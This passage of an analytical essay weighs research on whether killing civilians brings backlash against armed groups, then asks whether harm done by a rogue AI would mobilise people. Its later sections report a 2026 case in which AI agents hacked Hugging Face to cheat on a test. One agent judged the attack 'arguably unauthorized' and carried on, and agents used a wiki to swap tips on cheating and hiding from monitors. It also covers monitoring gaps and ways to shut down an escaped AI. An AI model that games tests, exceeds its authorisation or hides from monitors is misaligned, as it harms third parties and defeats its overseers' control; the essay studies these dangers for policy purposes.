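| LRA | Low after about 1994 | Clear | Usually none | Failed militias, American campaign | Loss of Sudan's support | Survives with few fighters |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Low outside the sect | Hidden until 1995 | Strong police | Members left, towns shunned the rest | Police raids planned before the attack | Violence ended |

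Each of these groups faced soldiers, police or an armed militia as well as public anger, and none fell to the anger alone. Backlash did the most damage when it gave those enemies something they lacked, such as inside information about AQI in Anbar or a permanent presence in the villages in Peru. It mostly got people killed where no capable ally was available.

The most damaging defections came from people close to the group. Hattab took hundreds of fighters out of the GIA, and the LRA shrank when its captives went home. By contrast, most of the people who marched after ETA murdered Blanco had not supported the group in the first place.

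How much each group depended on local people explains some of the differences between the groups. The GIA, AQI and the Shining Path all needed local people and lost ground after those people turned on them. But the RUF, which could do without local approval, still suffered badly from the Kamajors. In several cases, something other than indiscriminate killing also set off the backlash. The GIA murdered its own allies, AQI assassinated sheikhs, and the Shining Path closed markets. The table is therefore better evidence that abusive armed groups make enemies than that indiscriminate violence in particular causes their decline.

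The sample is also biased, since several of these groups are famous because they collapsed or called a ceasefire after an outrage. Suppose 40 out of 200 armed groups massacre civilians, and a quarter of all groups collapse within five years whatever they do. Ten groups will then have massacred civilians and collapsed, which would look like evidence of backlash even though the massacres made no difference. Testing whether massacres matter requires also counting the groups that massacred civilians and carried on, and the groups that collapsed without massacring anyone. The Taliban, for example, killed many Afghan civilians over two decades and took Kabul in August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving.

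### Winning, gaining concessions and surviving

Studies of many groups often disagree because they measure different kinds of success. A group wins if it gets what it is fighting for, such as control of the state. It gains a concession if the government gives it something less, such as talks, a prisoner release or a share of power. It survives if it can keep operating.

A militant group can survive or gain concessions without winning its war. None of the nine groups won, but the 1999 peace agreement gave the RUF a share of power, one of the largest concessions any rebel group could hope for. The LRA has survived for almost forty years without winning anything. Counting only victories would treat both groups the same as the GIA.

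The claim that backlash causes militant decline is mainly about whether groups survive. Most of the large studies measure whether groups win or gain concessions, so their finding that terrorism fails doesn't by itself show that it destroys the groups that use it.

### How seldom terrorist groups get what they want

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Abrahms compared the policy aims of 28 groups with what they achieved. The groups were all those that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001, including the GIA. He identified 42 aims from standard descriptions of the groups and rated the outcome of each as total success, partial success, limited success or no success.

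The groups achieved three of their 42 aims, or 7%. Two of those successes were Hezbollah's. The Lebanese Shiite group drove foreign forces out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and 2000. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets systematically failed, whatever kind of aim they had. A group could make some progress and still count as having failed. For example, Abrahms classed al-Qaeda among the groups that mainly attacked civilians, and rated its effort to expel the United States from the Persian Gulf a limited success.

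Abrahms used the official list to avoid choosing groups for their famous victories. He also thought the groups had had enough time to succeed, because on average they had been active since 1978. But the list is also biased, because a group that had won everything it wanted would probably have stopped fighting and would not be on it. Many of the aims, such as destroying Israel or founding an Islamic state in the Philippines, were also nearly hopeless by any method. With only three successes, two of them by one group, the comparison between civilian and military targets is based on very little evidence.

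The political scientist Robert Pape had reached a much more favourable conclusion about the effectiveness of suicide terrorism. He found that six of eleven campaigns between 1980 and 2003 led to significant policy changes. Abrahms objects that ten of the eleven targeted the same three countries, and that Pape counted small gains as victories. For instance, Pape credited Palestinian groups with two successes for Israel's limited withdrawals from parts of Gaza and the West Bank in 1994, although the number of Israeli settlers rose sharply in the same period. Much of the dispute is about whether a concession should count as a victory.

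Larger databases give results close to Abrahms's. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review chapter, reports that in three studies of hundreds of groups, including Cronin's, between 7% and 13% of groups achieved some or all of their aims. About 43% of groups ended by joining the political process, and police disrupted around 40%. Even the 7% to 13% success rates may be too high, because many databases leave out most groups that last less than a year. David Rapoport, a historian of terrorism, estimated that at least nine in ten terrorist groups don't last that long.

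However, small groups that fight states usually lose, and they might lose just as often if they never attacked civilians, so a low success rate is not evidence of backlash. A more useful test compares groups that attack civilians with similar groups that do not.

### Groups that attacked civilians and groups that did not

Abrahms attempted this comparison in 2012 with a sample of 125 violent campaigns by non-state groups. He describes the results in *El terrorismo es eficaz en la teoría, pero no en la práctica* (Abrahms 2016). Governments were significantly more likely to give in to groups that attacked military targets than to groups that attacked civilians. The difference remained after he allowed for the groups' capabilities, demands and other tactics.

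These controls address the objection that weak groups with extreme demands are the ones that attack civilians, but deciding what counts as success still requires judgement. Abrahms acknowledges that researchers who score the outcomes themselves have been accused of seeing what they expect to see, and that terrorists often make vague or shifting demands.

Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) compares rebel groups in civil wars since 1989, allowing for factors such as their strength relative to the government. Every group in her sample was fighting a war against a state, so the comparison leaves out very small cells. Rebels who used terrorism won less often than those who did not and were no more likely to obtain negotiated settlements, but their wars lasted longer. Fortna suggests that terrorism may help an organisation survive while making it less likely to achieve its political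 aims.

This result counts against the idea that backlash brings groups down. If killing civilians commonly destroyed the groups that did it, their wars should have been shorter on average. Terrorism may keep a group going because it takes few people and is hard to stop. Governments may also refuse to make peace with groups that bomb civilians, or rebels stuck in a long war may turn to bombing because nothing else has worked. None of these explanations involves supporters abandoning the group and so ending the war early. The average could still include a few collapses like that of the GIA.

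### Brutal groups that do not count as terrorists

Fortna does not code the RUF or the LRA as terrorist, although few rebels have treated civilians worse. Her definition covers deliberately indiscriminate attacks on public civilian targets that are meant to influence a wider audience. Polo and González quote her example in *The Power to Resist*, a study of when rebels use terrorism: "an attack on a public market is intended to influence the government, not shoppers." Much of the RUF's and LRA's violence falls outside this definition because it served to control, rob or abduct the people they attacked.

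The definition makes sense for a study of terrorism as a way to pressure governments, but it puts some extremely violent organisations in Fortna's comparison group. She compared rebels who bombed public places with rebels who did not, so her result doesn't tell us how cruel groups compare with restrained ones.

The effect on the result depends on how the brutal groups counted as non-terrorist fared. If they usually lost, including them made non-terrorist groups look less successful and hid some of the harm that attacking civilians does to a group's chances. If they usually did well, including them exaggerated that harm. The RUF is hard to place, since it won a place in government and then lost it. The RUF and the LRA also fought long wars, which would have raised the average length of wars without terrorism. The LRA's decades of fighting therefore do not explain Fortna's finding that wars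 with terrorism last longer.

### Do governments reward attacks on civilians?

The best evidence that killing civilians can benefit militants comes from monthly data on African civil wars from 1989 to 2010, which Thomas analyzed in *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014). Earlier studies had mostly recorded how a whole campaign turned out, which can hide concessions made partway through. Thomas found that rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to enter negotiations and received more concessions.

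Rebels value negotiations because governments seldom agree to them and because talks give rebels recognition. In Thomas's data, 64% of concessions occurred in months when talks took place. Of the 106 rebel groups, 36 had explicitly demanded negotiations. Governments have good reason to refuse, since talking to one violent group may encourage others to copy it.

Thomas explains the result through what she calls the power to hurt. When rebels kill people who cooperate with the government, they show that it cannot protect its supporters, who may then look to the rebels for safety. This weakens the government and makes it more willing to negotiate. But her argument is about selective attacks, and she notes that indiscriminate terrorism can backfire. Her argument is close to Kalyvas's argument about protectors, seen from the rebels' side.

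Reed Wood and Jacob Kathman's *Too Much of a Bad Thing?* (2013) reached a similar conclusion by counting civilians deliberately killed. In Good Authority's *Debating the benefits of rebel brutality*, they describe a sample of more than a hundred African insurgencies since the Cold War. A negotiated settlement became more likely as rebels killed more civilians, up to about 400 deaths a month, and less likely beyond that.

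Wood and Kathman think the later fall, which looks like backlash, happens because very violent rebels come to expect victory and turn down offers. They report preliminary evidence that such rebels were more likely to win outright. The turning point is uncertain. In an earlier post, *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, Wood said that killing might become counterproductive only when it approached thousands of deaths a month.

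They expect violence to help rebels because it harms the state more than it harms them, since a government needs order while rebels can benefit from disorder. The massacre in Freetown and the peace agreement that followed fit this account well, but Algeria fits it badly. Kalyvas's count of massacre deaths from late 1996 to the end of 1998 works out at very roughly 120 to 150 a month, well within the range where killing should have made a settlement more likely. The GIA got no settlement, but it had ruled out negotiating from the start, so its case is weak evidence on whether killing helps rebels who want a deal.

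The African studies also cannot rule out that stronger rebels both kill more people and get better offers. And a government may settle because it is weak rather than because the violence persuaded it.

Abrahms and Gottfried (2016), in *Does Terrorism Pay?*, found no evidence that terrorism brings concessions. Abrahms also reports that hostage-takers who kill civilians are less likely to obtain a ransom or a prisoner release. Hostage-taking is a cleaner test than a civil war because the demand is usually specific and the government either meets it or does not. However, a group that cannot get a ransom may still be able to force its way into peace talks.

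Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted:

| Study | Violence | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Abrahms (2006) | More attacks on civilian than on military targets | Stated policy aims |
| Abrahms (2012) | Civilian rather than military targets | Government compliance with demands |
| *Do Terrorists Win?* | Indiscriminate attacks on public targets, meant for a wider audience | How the war ended and how long it lasted |
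| Thomas | Number of attacks on non-military targets | Talks and concessions, month by month |
| *Too Much of a Bad Thing?* | Number of civilians killed intentionally | Negotiated settlement |

A rebel group can therefore gain talks in Thomas's data and still count as a failure by Abrahms's measure. Fewer than 18% of the 457 groups Cronin studied entered negotiations, and only about a third of the talks produced a peace agreement, which would be around 6% of all the groups.

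Some extremists attack civilians to prevent a compromise they oppose, so they succeed if negotiations fail. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter found in a small sample that parties to a civil war reached agreement in six out of ten cases without terrorist attacks, but in only one out of four with them. The Luxor attack may have had this aim, if exiled leaders meant to undermine the prisoners' ceasefire.

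### Voters under attack

Governments that refuse to give in often have their voters' support. Abrahms cites a study of France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States between 1990 and 2006, which found that terrorist attacks moved voters towards right-wing parties, and deadlier attacks moved them further. These parties are usually more opposed to negotiating with terrorists. In an exchange on H-Diplo, a forum for historians and political scientists, Abrahms argued that terrorism lowers the odds of a bargain "by strengthening politically intransigent hardliners".

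His explanation is that people infer attackers' aims from the effects of their attacks. If a group bombs commuter trains to force a troop withdrawal, passengers may conclude that it simply wants to kill them. Concessions then seem pointless because they would not satisfy such an enemy. This would explain why even groups with limited aims fail when they attack civilians.

Israeli voters are the most closely studied exception. Eric Gould and Esteban Klor (2010) compared Israelis' political opinions in places with different numbers of Palestinian attacks between 1988 and 2006. Local attacks made people more willing to give up territory. According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, support for concessions fell again once the violence passed a certain level, but attacks rarely reached that level.

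Gould and Klor also found that attacks increased the vote for right-wing parties, which seems to contradict their main result. They argue that these parties had moved towards accepting concessions, so a voter could switch to the right and still favour giving up more land than before. Someone who looked only at the vote would conclude that terrorism had hardened Israeli opinion.

This is strong evidence that violence can make the public it targets more willing to concede, because comparing places within one country removes many of the differences that make whole wars hard to compare. Gould and Klor did not test whether the Palestinians gained more than they would have by peaceful means. A shift in public opinion also may not change policy. Abrahms cites another study, which found that the Israeli government was much less likely to cede territory when Palestinians carried out terrorist attacks.

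The Madrid train bombings of March 2004 are also often cited as terrorism that worked. Three days after the attack, Spanish voters replaced the governing Popular Party with the Socialists, who had promised to bring Spanish troops home from Iraq. But the government had already been losing support, and some voters were punishing it for continuing to blame ETA after ETA had denied responsibility. The dispute over who was responsible may have brought the attackers closer to what they wanted.

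### Losing the argument without losing supporters

An attack can cause counter-mobilisation without any withdrawal of support. It may harden the enemy's voters, but those voters were never going to shelter the group's members or give it money, so the group may lose nothing at home.

*The effectiveness of terrorism* describes research in which violence against Israelis raised Palestinian support for the factions responsible, with Hamas gaining at the expense of smaller Islamist groups and Fatah at the expense of smaller secular ones. The same attacks could therefore make Hamas more popular among Palestinians while making an Israeli withdrawal less likely. The attacks failed to achieve policy results, but Hamas did not lose the supporters it depended on.

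Islamic State had a similar experience with foreign governments. It told the United States it would behead the American journalist James Foley because of American military operations against it in Iraq. The White House responded by expanding those operations and extending them to Syria. France greatly increased its part in the campaign after the January 2015 attacks in Paris. Abrahms rightly treats both as failures of coercion, but he accepts that terrorism can also attract recruits who are already radical, including members of more moderate rivals.

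Backlash depends heavily on who the victims are. The GIA killed Algerian villagers and AQI murdered Sunni sheikhs, so both groups were killing members of the communities they relied on. A group that kills only foreigners or members of a rival community has less to fear from its own side. Studies that put all civilian victims into one category cannot distinguish these situations, which may be the main reason they provide so little evidence about withdrawal of support.

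Some governments cannot harden their response. Britain gave up its mandate in Palestine after a campaign by Jewish armed groups that included the bombing of the King David Hotel in Jerusalem. According to the review chapter, which draws on work by the historian Bruce Hoffman, Britain was short of money after the Second World War, was under American pressure and could not sustain the repression needed to crush the revolt. As a foreign power it could also leave, which a government fighting for its own capital cannot do, so such a government will usually resist for longer.

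### Which groups choose to attack civilians

Armed groups choose their tactics, and their reasons can distort any comparison between groups that attack civilians and groups that do not. If groups turn to terrorism when they are already losing, terrorism will appear to have made them lose. Kalyvas raised the same problem about the GIA's massacres.

Polo and González studied when rebels turn to terrorism by matching monthly records of terrorist attacks with records of fighting. Nearly half of the insurgent groups active between 1970 and 2011 never used terrorism. Those that did tended to use it after heavy battlefield losses, when they badly needed recruits and had fewer other ways of attracting them.

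But losses led to terrorism only under certain conditions. One was that the government had a record of indiscriminate repression, so rebels could provoke it into attacking the people they hoped to win over. Another was strong hostility between the rebels' community and a different one. AQI tried to exploit such hostility by bombing Shiites. Where rebels expected a backlash, they refrained from terrorism even after serious defeats.

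These choices bias the comparison in opposite directions. Terrorism looks more damaging to the groups that use it than it is, because losing groups are more likely to use it. But the groups with most to fear from a backlash tend to avoid terrorism, so backlash looks milder than it would if all groups behaved alike. Peanuts would similarly look safer than they are in a study of only people who choose to eat them, because people with severe allergies avoid them. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

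Differences in groups' aims also complicate the comparison. *Extremism and Terrorism* (2024) used newer data on rebel groups from 1970 to 2013 and measured how extreme their aims were by how far they departed from the existing political order. It counted only deliberately indiscriminate attacks as terrorism, because nearly all rebels use selective violence to control people. Groups that wanted to change the state's political ideology, or to shift power between ethnic or religious communities, were more likely to use terrorism or used more of it. Such aims are hard to achieve by any method, so ignoring them would make terrorism appear responsible for some failures it did not cause. Abrahms's 2012 study accounted for groups' demands, which makes it more convincing than his count of 42 aims.

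Groups that wanted to secede were no more likely to use terrorism than groups that wanted only autonomy, although secession is the more extreme demand. The study's tentative explanation is that a new state needs other governments to recognise it, and bombing civilians makes recognition less likely. If this is right, secessionists have a reason to avoid terrorism even when their own people would forgive it.

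## Would harm done by a rogue AI mobilise people against it?

Armed groups suffered most from backlash when people knew whom to blame and had a capable ally. Neither condition is certain to hold for a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues unauthorised aims and that its developers and operators cannot readily stop. In the nearest real case, in July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. (An agent is a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision.) The agents injured nobody, so the case is much better evidence of how people respond to a scare than of how they would respond to a massacre.

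### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), an agent tried to leave its test environment around 9 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models and data, lasted from 11 to 13 July.

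Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the attacker had altered the models Hugging Face offers to the public. It had worked out that the attacker was a system of autonomous agents, but did not know which model powered them.

Reuters' sources said OpenAI realised its own agent was responsible only after reading this announcement, by which time Hugging Face had already called the FBI. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

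The agents were looking for answers that would help them cheat on the hacking test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and some copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) later updated its first statement to add that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Two months later, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (CNA, 2026) that OpenAI's agents had been hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site for weaknesses since May.

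Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone rogue. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said they had not: "It was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" fitted if it meant behaving far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals. He pointed out that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

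OpenAI's records support Hobbhahn's view. One agent noted in its written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before concluding that it still had a goal to meet. Other agents refused to take part. But the agents were only partly rogue by the definition used here, because although OpenAI failed to notice them at first, it could shut them down once it did.

### What the polls can show

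Americans distrusted AI well before the break-in. In February 2026, 58% told YouGov (2026) that they trusted it little or not at all. In June, 73% were worried about its increased use, up from 68% in 2023, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

Public opinion of AI was more hostile after the break-in, but the break-in may have had little to do with it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, compared with 19% in late 2024. If anger grew at a steady rate over those roughly twenty months, about ten of the eleven percentage points were added before OpenAI's disclosure. In the same survey, 59% favoured strict regulation and 25% wanted as little as possible.

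Other worries could explain the trend. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor, nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Nearly eight in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Semafor links the change in opinion to AI's spread through businesses and classrooms. Gallup (2026) notes that views of AI had worsened most among young adults.

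No poll seems to have asked about the break-in itself. The best way to measure its effect may be to repeat the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that asked Americans the same core questions in February–March and again in June–July. The second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so a third could be compared with it directly. For now there are no polls comparable to those in Jordan, where approval of attacks on civilians halved in the year of the Amman bombings.

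### Legislators, employees and chief executives

Politicians reacted much more visibly than the public. Two days after the disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models. One of them, Ted Lieu, presented it as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) also describes a bill from six House members that would require independent security audits. Senator Mark Warner had already proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency before the disclosure, and he then cited the break-in as support.

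Several later demands cited the incident as their reason. In late July *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), from the campaign group Public Citizen, called for a congressional investigation. In August Senate Democrats called the break-in a "dramatic example" of the risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. On 10 September Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley was opening an investigation. His letter to OpenAI also cited three researchers at Anthropic, a rival company, who had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, so his inquiry was partly a response to expert warnings.

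The connection is looser for "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July. The letter had 1,224 signatures and does not mention Hugging Face; the blogger thezvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories worried that AI might soon automate AI research and so improve faster than people could control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to work out ways of slowing AI development in case they were needed, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

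A letter with that many signatures, published a week after the disclosure, was probably in preparation beforehand. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. The signatures are also weak evidence that the break-in was not the main motive. By one rough count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI, where the incident happened, but the two workforces differ in other ways.

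The break-in still seems to have helped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists it as one of three disclosures that led people in the industry to consider slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". One signatory from OpenAI wrote that recent events showed that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, needed more resources. The blogger had thought it too early to make companies slow down, but after the break-in he concluded that OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix its models.

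On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that he warned swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that all four of the biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace that day. Amodei's warning resembles the July break-in, but The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* places his call a few days after a different event, the resignation of a researcher who accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The available evidence doesn't clearly show that the break-in led to the chief executives' calls.

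### Anger at the developer

Nearly all the anger was aimed at OpenAI. Hawley called the company's handling of the test "reckless". House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that it had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened, and a letter released by Representative Casar's office (2026) raised its possible negligence and "culpability". Clem Delangue, chief executive of the victim, Hugging Face, was more forgiving and saw "no malicious intent on their part", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

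Loyalty and fear affect whom civilians blame for a bombing, but blaming the developer made practical sense in this case. Senators can question a company and fine it, and the company can switch off its models. If a rogue AI is still running on its developer's computers, anger at the developer may be the most useful kind of counter-mobilisation. That anger is less useful if the AI has escaped to computers the developer does not control.

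This kind of anger also gives developers a reason to conceal their failures. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant programming site over about two months, using it to swap tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

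American law did not require OpenAI to disclose either episode. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within fifteen days, or within two days for the worst, and the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki. The revelation brought more anger, including a letter released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) that accused OpenAI's agents of a "more sprawling" campaign than the company had admitted. If the public punishes developers for what they disclose, they may disclose less, unless the public punishes concealment more heavily.

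### Will people heed a warning shot?

A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to show the danger of worse ones but small enough to leave time to respond. OpenAI used the term for the Hugging Face break-in. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) says that recent reports of agents cheating and hacking should be "a warning shot to us all".

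People who hope for warning shots expect AI systems to be able to do noticeable damage some time before they can overpower anyone. They also expect early systems to be clumsy enough to leave evidence and get caught. Each incident would make the danger more concrete, and people who ignored arguments about future machines may listen after an attack on a real company. On this view, a rogue AI would provoke opposition to itself, much as AQI did in Anbar.

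The optimistic argument depends on how much time there is and on how persuasive each incident is. Suppose each incident has a probability p of starting a serious response, whatever happened after earlier ones. The chance that at least one of n incidents does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In an invented example, incidents happen every three months, each has an independent 20% chance of prompting a serious response, and that response takes eighteen months to put in place. If AI able to overpower people arrives two years after the first incident, only the first three incidents come early enough to help, and the chance of a response in time is 49%. If that AI takes four years to arrive, eleven incidents come early enough and the chance rises to 91%. If each incident has only a 5% chance of prompting a response, the figures fall to 14% and 43%.

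Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think p is low. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they do not count on early accidents to prevent this. They expect people to be confused about what happened, blame the wrong cause and settle for weak measures.

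Yudkowsky had set out part of the reasoning in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It draws on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth did so when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky inferred that people can leave when a fire alarm sounds without looking foolish, because each person knows that everyone else has been warned too. He thought there would be many warning signs about AI, but none that would have this effect.

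The events of 2026 give some support to each side. In response to the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Legislators had bills ready within days. Chief executives who had raced one another for years agreed publicly to slow down, which is close to the social permission that Yudkowsky thought would be missing.

Hugging Face also could not tell whose agents had attacked it, and considered both a hijacked commercial model and a freely downloadable one. Delangue guessed from the agents' skill that they came from a leading lab, but this was not confirmed until OpenAI searched its own records and admitted the agents were its own. After Aum Shinrikyo's gas attack in Matsumoto, Japan, suspicion fell on an innocent man for months, which gave the sect time to prepare another attack. An AI that could hide its tracks, or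 whose developer stayed silent, could gain time in the same way.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. Outside investigators later had only a few days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only about a week of events.

As for weak measures, Soares complained that readers of "Pacing the Frontier" would take its "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments and hack companies. He fears much more capable systems that could hide their actions and improve themselves, and he doubts that security measures would contain them. Much of OpenAI's response consisted of security measures, including stronger isolation and closer monitoring, that would probably have stopped the July break-in. By September the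 company was also releasing Astra, a model that its own researchers described as harder to monitor than the previous one.

David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that people keep putting off regulation until after the next incident, when "the AI is going to be smarter". If he is right, later incidents may be more frightening but leave less time to act, so waiting for a clearer warning could be a mistake even if one eventually comes.

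### What earlier disasters led to

Governments have often made international agreements after a shock, although the delay has varied a great deal:

| Shock | Agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* sinks, April 1912 | Convention on safety at sea, January 1914 | 21 months |
| American bomb test irradiates a Japanese fishing crew, March 1954 | Partial ban on nuclear tests, August 1963 | Over 9 years |
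| Scientists report a hole in the ozone layer, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months |
| Chernobyl reactor explodes, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance, September 1986 | 5 months |
| Covid-19 emergency, January 2020 | Pandemic agreement, May 2025 | Over 5 years |

The number of deaths does not explain why some agreements came faster than others. Covid-19 killed millions of people and produced one of the slowest agreements, while the ozone hole, which had no identifiable victims, produced a faster one. How much governments had to give up seems to matter more. After Chernobyl, they gave up little by promising to warn one another of nuclear accidents and to help if asked. The test ban restricted weapons that the nuclear powers thought essential, and getting it took years of protest and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

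Preparation also helped. The International Atomic Energy Agency had guidelines on reporting accidents before Chernobyl, and governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer two months before scientists announced the hole. The political scientist Thomas Birkland found something similar within the United States when he compared policy after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). An organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for change, while hurricanes, which largely lacked such a community, had less effect on policy. Kalyvas's point that angry villagers can resist only where an organisation exists to use their anger seems to apply to legislatures too.

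These examples are a biased sample, because a list of agreements leaves out the disasters that led to none. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands in December 1984, but the international convention on major industrial accidents came almost nine years later, and few countries have ratified it. The table is therefore not evidence that a shock usually brings a treaty.

The record does not fully support either side of the warning-shot debate. It suggests that an AI incident could quickly bring rules on reporting accidents, since these impose little burden and the European Union already has some. Limits on development would probably take longer, because companies and governments would have to give up something they value. That is a problem for the optimists if only the limits would make people safe. The pessimists have to explain why the response to an incident with no casualties was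 so fast. It was fast partly because, as with the earthquakes, people already had proposals. Warner had his testing plan, and Anthropic had asked for a pause mechanism about five weeks before the break-in.

### Could alarmed people do anything?

A frightened public can protect itself only if somebody knows how to stop the AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, examined how developers and governments would detect such an emergency, alert the right people and contain the system. It found serious gaps at each stage, starting with the lack of a shared understanding of what counts as a loss of control.

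A year later, the July break-in exposed several of these gaps. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. The company calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects staff to pause suspicious activity if they cannot rule out a serious problem within thirty minutes.

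Hugging Face detected the intruders with its own AI, but the commercial models it first tried to use to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. As a specialist AI company, Hugging Face knew where to find a substitute, but a hospital or a water company might not.

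The proposed kill switch would also settle who has the authority to order a shutdown. Such an order works only if the company receiving it still controls the model. OpenAI could lock away the research model behind the break-in because it had the only known copy. Stopping an AI that had copied itself to thousands of machines around the world would require far more drastic measures.

Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, considered three of them in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). One was to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics below. Another was to shut down the global internet, and the third was to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He judged none reliable. The pulse and the shutdown would also badly hurt the people they were meant to protect, and the hunting programs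 might themselves escape control.

The expense of such measures makes delay likely. Suppose a shutdown costs C and has a probability e of working, and that an unchecked rogue AI would cause losses of L. If q is the probability that the AI really is out of control, the shutdown is worth ordering when

q × e × L > C, which is the same as q > C/(e × L).

With invented figures of $20 billion for C and $1,000 billion for L, a shutdown that has a 50% chance of working is worth ordering once q passes 4%. If the chance is only 10%, the threshold rises to 20%. Evidence takes time to gather, and a spreading AI becomes harder to stop in the meantime. Officials may therefore grow more certain of the danger while e, the chance that a shutdown works, falls, and never find a shutdown worthwhile. The risk of extinction would make L far larger and lower the threshold, but only for officials who believed extinction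 was possible.

Slowing down AI development before any emergency would also be expensive. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. President Donald Trump's government would have to lead any such effort, but he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI when the chief executives made their calls in September.

### How a threat gains from divided victims

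People who agree about a danger may still not act together. In *Divide and Conquer* (2010), Eric Posner, Kathryn Spier and Adrian Vermeule analysed how an opponent can exploit this. One of their models is the stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if all of them take part, and anyone who turns up alone gets nothing.

Suppose that five governments can contain a rogue AI if all of them join in. Success is worth 10 to each government and joining costs 4. A government that believes the effort will succeed with probability P gains by joining if

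10P > 4, which means P > 40%.

The effort succeeds only if all four other governments join. If each joins independently with the same probability, that probability has to be about 80% for P to reach 40%, since 0.8⁴ is roughly 0.4. If the AI offers a benefit worth 3 to any government that stays out, joining is worthwhile only if 10P > 4 + 3. P then has to exceed 70%, so each government must be about 91% sure of every other one. The AI has made the governments less sure of one another without becoming any stronger.

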